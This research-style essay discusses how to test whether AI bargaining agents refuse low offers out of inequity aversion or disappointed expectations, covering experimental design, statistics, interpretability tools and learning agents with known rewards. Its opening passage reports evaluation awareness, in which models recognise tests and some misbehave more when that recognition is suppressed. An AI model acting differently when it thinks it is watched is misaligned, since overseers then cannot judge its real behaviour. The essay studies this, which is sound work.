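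Counting such comments doesn't measure awareness reliably, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about its own tests, in which models very rarely mentioned an evaluation. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such comments. In some cases, the change made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

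A model that notices an ultimatum test may refuse a low offer to show concern for fairness, or accept it to show that it can reason about payoffs, and it's hard to predict which. If the model is equally aware of the test in every condition, this should raise or lower refusals in all of them without necessarily creating a difference between them. Awareness is a bigger problem when one condition looks more artificial than another. For instance, an offer from a machine, where nobody receives the rest of the money, is more obviously an experiment than an offer from a business partner.

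Presenting the offer as an ordinary purchase, with a new conversation for each offer, should make the test less obvious. The experimenter can also run every condition twice, once disguised and once openly described as an experiment. If the conditions differ only in the open version, the model is probably responding to the test.

### Asking the model why it refused

A model's explanation of its refusal would be an easy way to choose between these causes if it were accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models explain their choices, using preferences they had created through training. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as someone choosing between flats. They gave each person random weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and never stated the weights in the training examples.

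The researchers then estimated the weights from each model's new choices and asked the model, in separate sessions, how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training the models to report weights accurately raised both correlations to about 0.75 and also helped them report preferences that the researchers hadn't created.

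So a model's account of its choices can contain real information, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Bargaining is also a harder case than this test if the gap and the shortfall always rise together. The model may call a low offer "unfair" because that is the usual word for it, even if its choice depended on the forecast. Researchers could check its account by varying the gap and the forecast separately, but its choices would then already show which one it was responding to.

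The reasoning a model writes before answering has similar limits. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The written steps usually stayed very similar, and only the reason given at the end changed. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer. A paragraph about fairness before a refusal is therefore weak evidence that fairness caused the refusal.

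Asking an agent for its reasons can also influence its choice. In some versions of the punishment task in *Outraged AI*, participants answered a maths question instead of reporting their emotions, or reported nothing. Researchers who ask an agent for its forecast or reasons in a bargaining test could use the same controls.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a cause that doesn't appear in its output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that interpret such activity. They first had an AI investigator find unexpected behaviour and edit the prompt to identify the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of some code in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

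Another AI system then predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. They often revealed relevant concepts but rarely showed how the concepts were connected. For the edits that changed behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

These were large effects, because an edit counted as changing the behaviour only if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points. The tools would probably do no better at explaining a 10-point difference in refusals.

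Such tools can also be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that one kind, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, makes false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent. Other tools answer questions about internal activity but don't show how likely their answers are to be right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that these work better when they score a list of possible answers. A researcher could therefore have one score "the counterpart gets more" against "the offer is below the forecast". But Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested the method on secret words that researchers had trained into models, so the right answers were known, whereas the reason for a refusal isn't known in advance.

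Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence of cause than reading it, but the researcher still has to identify what has changed. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, researchers trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.3's internal activity before its choices. They labelled accepted ultimatum offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". The classifier was 82% accurate on new preference trials, but accepting an offer needn't be altruistic, since it also earns the responder money. The classifier may have learned to detect the size of the offer, because the model tended to accept larger ones. It would need training examples in which the gap between the players' payoffs and the shortfall from what the model expected varied independently to separate reactions to the two.

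## How could an experiment separate the two in an AI bargaining agent?

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the agent the same offer every time while independently varying what it expects and what a peer gets. Nobody appears to have run the design proposed below, but most of its parts come from earlier experiments with animals, people or language models.

### One offer in four situations

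The agent settles a one-off deal for its user. The pot is 100 dollars, and the counterpart offers the agent 30 and would keep 70. The agent's forecast is either 30 or 50 and a peer's deal is also either 30 or 50, which gives four combinations, or cells. Each trial has five steps:

1. The agent reads the rules. There are no counteroffers or later rounds, refusing leaves it and the counterpart with nothing, and its user prefers any positive amount to nothing.
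2. It learns that a peer in the same position has agreed a deal worth 30 or 50 dollars with a different counterpart. The rest of the peer's pot goes back to the platform that runs the deals.
3. It reads a pricing tool's forecast of its own offer, which is 30 or 50 dollars, give or take 20. The tool has already taken the peer's deal into account.
4. It states the offer it expects.
5. It receives the offer of 30 and accepts or refuses. A refusal also cancels the peer's deal.

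The agent sees the peer's deal before stating its forecast, because a deal shown afterwards could change the forecast without the experimenter noticing. The peer needs a separate pot because a better deal for the peer from the same counterpart would reduce that counterpart's total earnings.

The pricing tool replaces the histograms that Vavra and colleagues used, because the agent could also learn from a histogram of past offers what its peers have been getting. Both forecasts have the same margin of error, since the spread of expected offers can also affect refusals. An offer of 30 is possible under either forecast.

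A refusal has to cancel the peer's deal too, because an agent that dislikes being behind has no reason to refuse if the peer stays ahead anyway. With several other parties, Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages the amounts by which the agent is behind each of them, then subtracts α times that average from the agent's own payoff. If the agent is offered 30 and the counterpart keeps 70, the agent is 40 behind the counterpart. When the peer also gets 30, the average gap is 20, and accepting is worth 30 − 1.2 × 20 = 6 to an agent with an α of 1.2. When the peer gets 50, the average gap is 30, and accepting is worth 30 − 1.2 × 30 = −6. Refusing leaves everyone with nothing and is worth 0, so this agent refuses only when the peer gets 50.

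The table shows where each account predicts more refusals.

| Account | Forecast 30, peer 30 | Forecast 30, peer 50 | Forecast 50, peer 30 | Forecast 50, peer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, towards the peer | Fewer | More | Fewer | More |
| Inequity aversion, towards the counterpart only | Same in all | Same in all | Same in all | Same in all |
| Reward disappointment | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
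| Frustration and anger | Fewer | Fewer | More | More |
| Social disappointment | Same in all | Same in all | Same in all | Same in all |
| Contrast effect | Fewer | More | More | More |

Like the expectation formula, the reward disappointment row assumes that a shortfall counts against accepting but not against refusing. An agent with both reward disappointment and inequity aversion towards the peer should refuse most often in the last cell.

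The number 50 appears in three of the four cells, and merely reading it might make 30 look worse through the contrast effect. To control for this, a fifth cell sets both the forecast and the peer's deal at 30, but tells the agent that a seller withdrew a deal worth 50 before anyone could take it. In the other four cells, the same sentence gives the withdrawn deal's value as 30. The fifth cell is the counterpart of the grape in the empty cage. If the withdrawn deal of 50 raises refusals as much as a peer's deal of 50 does, the peer isn't the cause.

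### Three variations

In one variation, a random device draws the offer, and the agent knows this from the start. Social disappointment predicts fewer refusals, while inequity aversion and reward disappointment predict no change. Engelmann and colleagues tested the social disappointment account by comparing a person with a machine.

This variation also helps interpret an effect of the forecast. Engelmann and colleagues sometimes describe social disappointment as a reaction to worse treatment than the animal expected from the experimenter. If an AI agent reacts this way, a high forecast should make it refuse more often when the counterpart chose the offer, but not when a device drew it. If a high forecast increases refusals equally in both cases, the agent is more likely reacting to the amount.

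A second variation still lets the counterpart choose the offer but removes its better options. After stating its forecast, the agent learns either that the counterpart could offer at most 30 or that it could have offered up to 70. If social disappointment drives refusals, the agent should refuse less often with the lower limit. The agent must not learn the limit before making its forecast, because it would not expect 50 if it knew that 30 was the maximum. This variation tests the same explanation as the random device, but without making the offer look like part of an experiment.

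In the third variation, the peer keeps its deal even if the agent refuses. This tests whether the agent refuses to close the gap between them. The agent with an α of 1.2 would now accept in every cell, since accepting is better by 24 whatever the peer gets. If a better deal for the peer still raises refusals, the agent may be protesting or applying a norm about what similar agents should get, but it isn't following Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

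The third variation can also reveal whether concern for the peer makes the agent refuse less often. In the main version, refusing costs the peer its 50 dollars, so an agent that is reluctant to cause that loss will refuse less often, which could hide inequity aversion. If refusals rise when the peer's deal is safe, the agent was probably accepting some offers for the peer's sake.

Running all four cells in the main version and in each variation, plus the extra cell, gives 17 conditions.

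### Checking the forecast and the cost of refusing

The agent's stated forecasts should average close to the tool's forecast of 30 or 50 and shouldn't depend on the peer's deal. Before looking at refusals, the experimenter should check this in a pilot and drop any wording that fails. Dropping individual answers afterwards is riskier, because the agent may also react differently to the offer in sessions where it ignores the tool's forecast. Half the sessions should leave out the question asking for the agent's forecast, since answering it might make a shortfall more noticeable.

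A model may also infer more from the forecast than the experimenter intended. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that a product cost 8 dollars instead of 5. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. A forecast of 50 might similarly suggest that the user's goods are worth more, which would be a good reason to refuse 30. The prompt should therefore state that the goods have no other buyer and no value to the user if the deal fails.

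A drawback of this solution is that the model can give facts spelled out in the prompt more weight than it would in an ordinary negotiation. Lin describes an alternative, telling the model what the experiment is changing. This restored plausible demand curves, but it may also change how the model decides. Running the test both ways would show whether the choice of method affects the results.

Refusing an offer should reduce what the agent can achieve in its task. For example, its task could be to buy spare parts at 10 dollars each, with a score that depends on how many it buys. Accepting an offer of 30 dollars would let it buy three parts, and refusing would leave it unable to buy any. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the model answers only "ACCEPT" or "REJECT". The agent could answer the same way here, but the software would carry out its decision, and the agent would then have to buy parts with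 whatever money it received.

Some agents will accept 30 dollars in every condition. That means only that neither pattern is strong enough to make them reject 30 dollars, so the experimenter could repeat the test with an offer of 10 dollars.

The experiment should use at least 20 wordings of the prompt, with amounts in dollars, euros or points and with "accept" and "reject" in both orders. An effect that appears across 20 wordings is less likely to come from the phrasing of one of them. Lin reports that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had found in GPT models. *Representation Without Control* (2026) raises a related concern about tests for the realization effect, a human tendency to treat settled losses differently from losses on paper. In these tests, only the prompt's wording indicates whether a loss is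 settled, so a model that is sensitive to wording could appear to show the effect without representing the distinction. The same problem could arise here, because the forecast and the peer's deal are also conveyed only by the prompt.

### Why 400 samples are not 400 subjects

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an experimenter can run the same prompt many times and get different answers, as Corazzini and colleagues did. But 400 answers from a model are not equivalent to answers from 400 people.

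If one model answers the same prompt 400 times, the results are more like 400 answers from one person to one question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many.

The size of the problem depends on how similar the answers to one prompt are. If n answers to a prompt have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other, they contain as much information about prompts in general as this many independent answers:

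n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when tested in Indian languages, estimated a correlation of 0.31 between answers to the same harmless prompt. At that correlation, 400 answers to one prompt give about as much information as three independent answers. Spreading the 400 answers evenly over 20 prompts raises that to about 58. The study's answers came from several models and languages, so repeated answers from a single model are probably even more alike.

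Comparisons between cells are less affected if every wording appears in every cell, because a wording that makes the agent refuse more often in general does so in both cells, and the effect cancels out. The remaining uncertainty arises because the forecast or the peer's deal affects refusals more under some wordings than others. Taking more samples of the same wording doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

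### A statistical model

A mixed logistic model takes both kinds of variation into account. Its fixed effects describe the average influence of each condition, and its random effects describe how wordings and models differ from that average. For wording w and model m:

log-odds of refusing = b₀ + b₁·S + (b₂ + f_w + f_m)·F + (b₃ + p_w + p_m)·P + b₄·F·P + a_w + a_m

- S is 1 if the number 50 appears as a forecast, a peer's deal or a withdrawn deal, and 0 otherwise.
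- F is 1 if the forecast is 50, and 0 if it is 30.
- P is 1 if the peer's deal is 50, and 0 if it is 30.
- a_w and a_m describe how often refusals occur with a given wording or model in general.
- f_w, f_m, p_w and p_m describe how strongly a given wording or model responds to the forecast and the peer's deal.

The coefficient b₂ tests for reward disappointment by measuring the effect of expecting 50 beyond that of merely reading the number. The coefficient b₃ tests for inequity aversion towards a peer by measuring the effect of the peer's deal, again beyond that of reading the number. The coefficient b₄ shows whether the two effects strengthen or weaken each other. This follows *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, which coded inequity and disappointment separately.

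Terms that let each AI model respond differently are important because opposite responses can cancel out in an average. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts depend on the language of a story. The average effect was close to zero because some models judged Chinese stories more harshly and others more leniently. The statistical analysis allowed for differences in the models' overall harshness, but not in their responses to language. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models' performance across languages, handles this problem by estimating a separate coefficient for each model.

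These extra terms need a lot of data. Vavra and colleagues tried to fit a statistical model that let each participant respond differently, but their software couldn't find a stable solution, so they let participants differ only in their overall refusal rates. In a workflow paper, Lin suggests using 20 or more models to get stable estimates of how models vary, and advises treating results from fewer than five as a description of those models alone. An experimenter interested in only one agent can drop the terms for models and keep those for wordings.

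Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the experimenter should mix trials from all conditions in random order instead of finishing one condition before starting the next. Otherwise, the effect of an update could be mistaken for an effect of the forecast.

### An invented result

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 models each answer 20 wordings once in each of the five cells of the main version, giving 400 answers per cell.

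| Invented data | Refusals out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 30, peer 30 | 80 | 20% |
| Forecast 30, peer 30, withdrawn deal of 50 | 100 | 25% |
| Forecast 30, peer 50 | 108 | 27% |
| Forecast 50, peer 30 | 180 | 45% |
| Forecast 50, peer 50 | 188 | 47% |

Refusals rise from 20% to 27% when the peer gets 50, but they also rise to 25% when nobody gets the 50. Compared with that second cell, the peer's deal multiplies the odds of refusing by only 1.11, while a forecast of 50 multiplies them by 2.45. A careless analysis would compare only the 20% and 27% rates, treat all the answers as independent, and find inequity aversion with a p-value of about 0.02.

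Suppose the mixed model gives similar estimates, with 95% intervals of 0.75 to 1.65 for the peer's deal and 1.6 to 3.8 for the forecast. The forecast clearly matters. The data don't show that the peer's deal matters, but they don't rule it out, since an effect at the top of its interval would raise a refusal rate of 25% to about 35%.

The variations narrow down the explanation. Suppose that, with a forecast of 50 and a peer's deal of 30, the models refuse 45% of offers the counterpart chose freely, 43% of those a device drew and 44% of those made when 30 was the most the counterpart could offer. Social disappointment predicts clearly fewer refusals in the last two cases, so it isn't the main cause. Suppose also that, with a forecast of 30 and a peer's deal of 50, the models refuse 28% of offers when the peer keeps its deal and 27% in the main version. These rates are almost the same, so there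 is no sign that the models were sparing the peer.

Whether these invented models refuse an offer depends mainly on what they expected, as reward disappointment predicts. If they are averse to getting less than a peer, the effect is too small for this experiment to detect.

Frustration and anger would produce the same results in the versions so far, because every refusal also costs the counterpart 70 dollars. Another version could separate the two by letting the counterpart keep its 70 dollars after a refusal. Only reward disappointment predicts that the forecast would still affect refusals in that version. The same version would help to explain the 20% of refusals in the first cell, where the forecast and the peer's deal were both 30 dollars. Inequity aversion towards the counterpart may explain those refusals, and if it does, they would disappear when the counterpart keeps its money.

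### Trying the test on agents with known rewards

Nobody knows in advance why a language model refuses an offer, so results from language models can't show whether the test gives the right answer. An experimenter can check the test on reinforcement-learning agents, whose rewards the experimenter wrote.

An AI bargaining agent can take the offer, the forecast and the peer's deal as numbers. One agent could have the inequity-averse reward with an α of 1.2, and another could have the expectation formula with a γ of 1.8. Both would refuse an offer of 30 when they value accepting it at −6, which happens for the first agent when the peer gets 50 and for the second when the forecast is 50 (30 − 1.8 × 20 = −6). The test should identify both agents correctly, find both patterns in an agent with both penalties, and find neither in an agent that cares only about its own money.

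The experimenter could also train language models on choices that these formulas generate, much as Plunkett and colleagues created known preferences in GPT-4o. This would be a harder check, because a language model could respond to the wording as well as the numbers.

Researchers have been building inequity-averse learning agents for several years. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to games in which several agents move around a grid, collect apples and fine each other. Agent i learns from the reward

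u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is the reward the agent has just received, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. The comparison uses smoothed payoffs, e, instead of the latest rewards. Each agent's smoothed payoff changes at every step:

new e = d × old e + latest reward

The factor d is between 0 and 1, so older rewards gradually count for less. Without smoothing, two agents that took turns eating apples would each appear behind half the time.

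Hughes and colleagues found that the two kinds of inequity aversion helped in different games. In one game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, and agents that disliked being ahead were more willing to clean. In the other, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. Agents that disliked being behind fined those that overpicked, and even one agent with this dislike among five improved the outcome, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

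They also tested their reward in simpler games that resemble laboratory experiments. In one, two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that removes the apples its neighbour hasn't yet collected. Purely selfish agents had no reason to press it, but agents with disadvantageous inequity aversion did so even though they gained no apples. This is good evidence that the formula produces the intended behaviour, at least when the agent gives up nothing to reduce the gap.

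Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results from this reward with an α of 5. An agent with that α would refuse 30 in all four cells of the main version, so the test couldn't detect that the peer's payment affects its reward. The reward also gives less weight to earlier payments. With a d of 0.9, a payment of 50 that the peer received three steps earlier counts as only about 36, so the gap to an agent that has just received 30 is about 6 instead of 20. Paying both agents at the same step avoids this problem.

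### Why a prediction error is not a preference

It might seem that every reinforcement-learning agent is prone to disappointment, because such agents learn from reward prediction errors. In a one-step task, the error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. In longer tasks, the calculation also includes the reward that the agent now expects later. The agent then corrects its prediction:

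new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × error

If an agent predicts a reward of 50 for accepting an offer and gets 30, its prediction error is −20. With a learning rate of 0.1, its new prediction is 48. The agent chooses the option with the higher predicted reward, so if it predicts 0 for refusing, it will accept again. The error changes its prediction, but the agent doesn't choose actions to avoid negative errors.

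A designer can make prediction errors part of the reward. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave learning agents a reward with three parts:

w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The first part is the ordinary reward, r. The second is an expectation term, in which Q is the agent's current estimate of what the action is worth. The third is a comparison term, in which ρ now stands for an aspiration level, an amount the designer tells the agent to aim for. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

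Dubey and colleagues tested whether the extra terms help agents learn. In a small grid where agents searched for food, those with only the comparison term collected an average of 2,097 units of reward, compared with 1,322 for those with only the ordinary reward. Empty squares fell short of the comparison agents' aspiration level, so these agents soon moved on to squares they hadn't tried. When the food changed location during the agent's lifetime, a combination of the expectation and comparison terms did best.

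Neither term can be used unchanged to model either explanation. The comparison term does not include another agent, although Dubey and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn its aspiration level, ρ, from its peers. Even if ρ is set to a peer's deal of 50, accepting 30 gives −20 and refusing gives −50, so the agent accepts.

More strangely, the expectation term can make an agent refuse an offer because the previous one gave it less than it expected. Suppose this term is the agent's only reward, with a weight of 1, and the agent estimates the value of accepting at 50 and of refusing at 0. It accepts an offer without seeing the amount and gets 30. Its reward is 30 − 50 = −20, which is 70 below its estimate of 50. With a learning rate of 0.9, which Dubey and colleagues used in one experiment, the estimate falls by 63 to −13. This is lower than the 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses the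 next offer.

An ordinary agent with the same learning rate would lower its estimate only to 32 and keep accepting. But if the first agent occasionally tries accepting again, its estimate for an offer of 30 eventually settles at 15, and from then on it accepts. Such an agent would be a useful check on the test, because once it has finished learning, expectations are still part of its reward, but its choices should show no reward disappointment on the test.

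*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) makes expected prediction error the agent's goal. Over time, the agent's expected errors add up to the true value of its situation minus its current estimate of that value. For a single decision, the estimate is constant, so the agent still takes the larger amount.

The goal matters when the agent chooses what to pursue. Suppose the agent expects 50 from one counterpart but would get 30, and expects 10 from another but would get 20. An agent seeking positive errors would prefer the second counterpart, if it could anticipate the errors, and would earn less money. Seeking positive errors might therefore affect whom an agent bargains with, but not which offers it refuses.

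### Newer agents with mixed reference points

Hughes and colleagues' agents are still a standard point of comparison, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Some successors to these agents would be harder to classify with the proposed test because their rewards combine a peer's payoff with the agent's own experience.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) converts each agent's smoothed payoff to a position between the lowest and highest that the agent has had so far, then compares these positions between agents. This is meant to avoid treating natural differences between agents as unfairness. If an agent's payoffs have ranged from 0 to 30 and a peer's from 0 to 50, then 30 for the agent and 50 for the peer both count as 1, and there is no gap. But if the agent once had 60, its 30 counts as only 0.5 and it is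 behind. A higher past payoff therefore makes the current one look less fair, which would be easy to mistake for a contrast effect. To test this agent properly, the experimenter would have to vary its earlier rewards as well as the peer's deal.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each agent learns from its own experience what an event is worth, then uses this to estimate what a peer gets from a similar event. The inequity-averse formula uses these estimates in place of the peer's true rewards. In the river-cleaning game, groups of these agents earned more in total than groups that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off member earned more than twice as much.

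An agent like this could look disappointed when it is averse to inequity. If its own deals have usually been worth 50, it will assume that a peer's similar deal is also worth 50, and an offer of 30 will seem worse than what the peer got. Raising its expectations through experience would also raise its estimate of the peer's payoff. One version of the reward adds what the agent would expect to earn later in the peer's position. The proposed test avoids part of this problem by stating the peer's deal in dollars, but the experimenter would have to make sure that the agent uses that figure instead of its own estimate.
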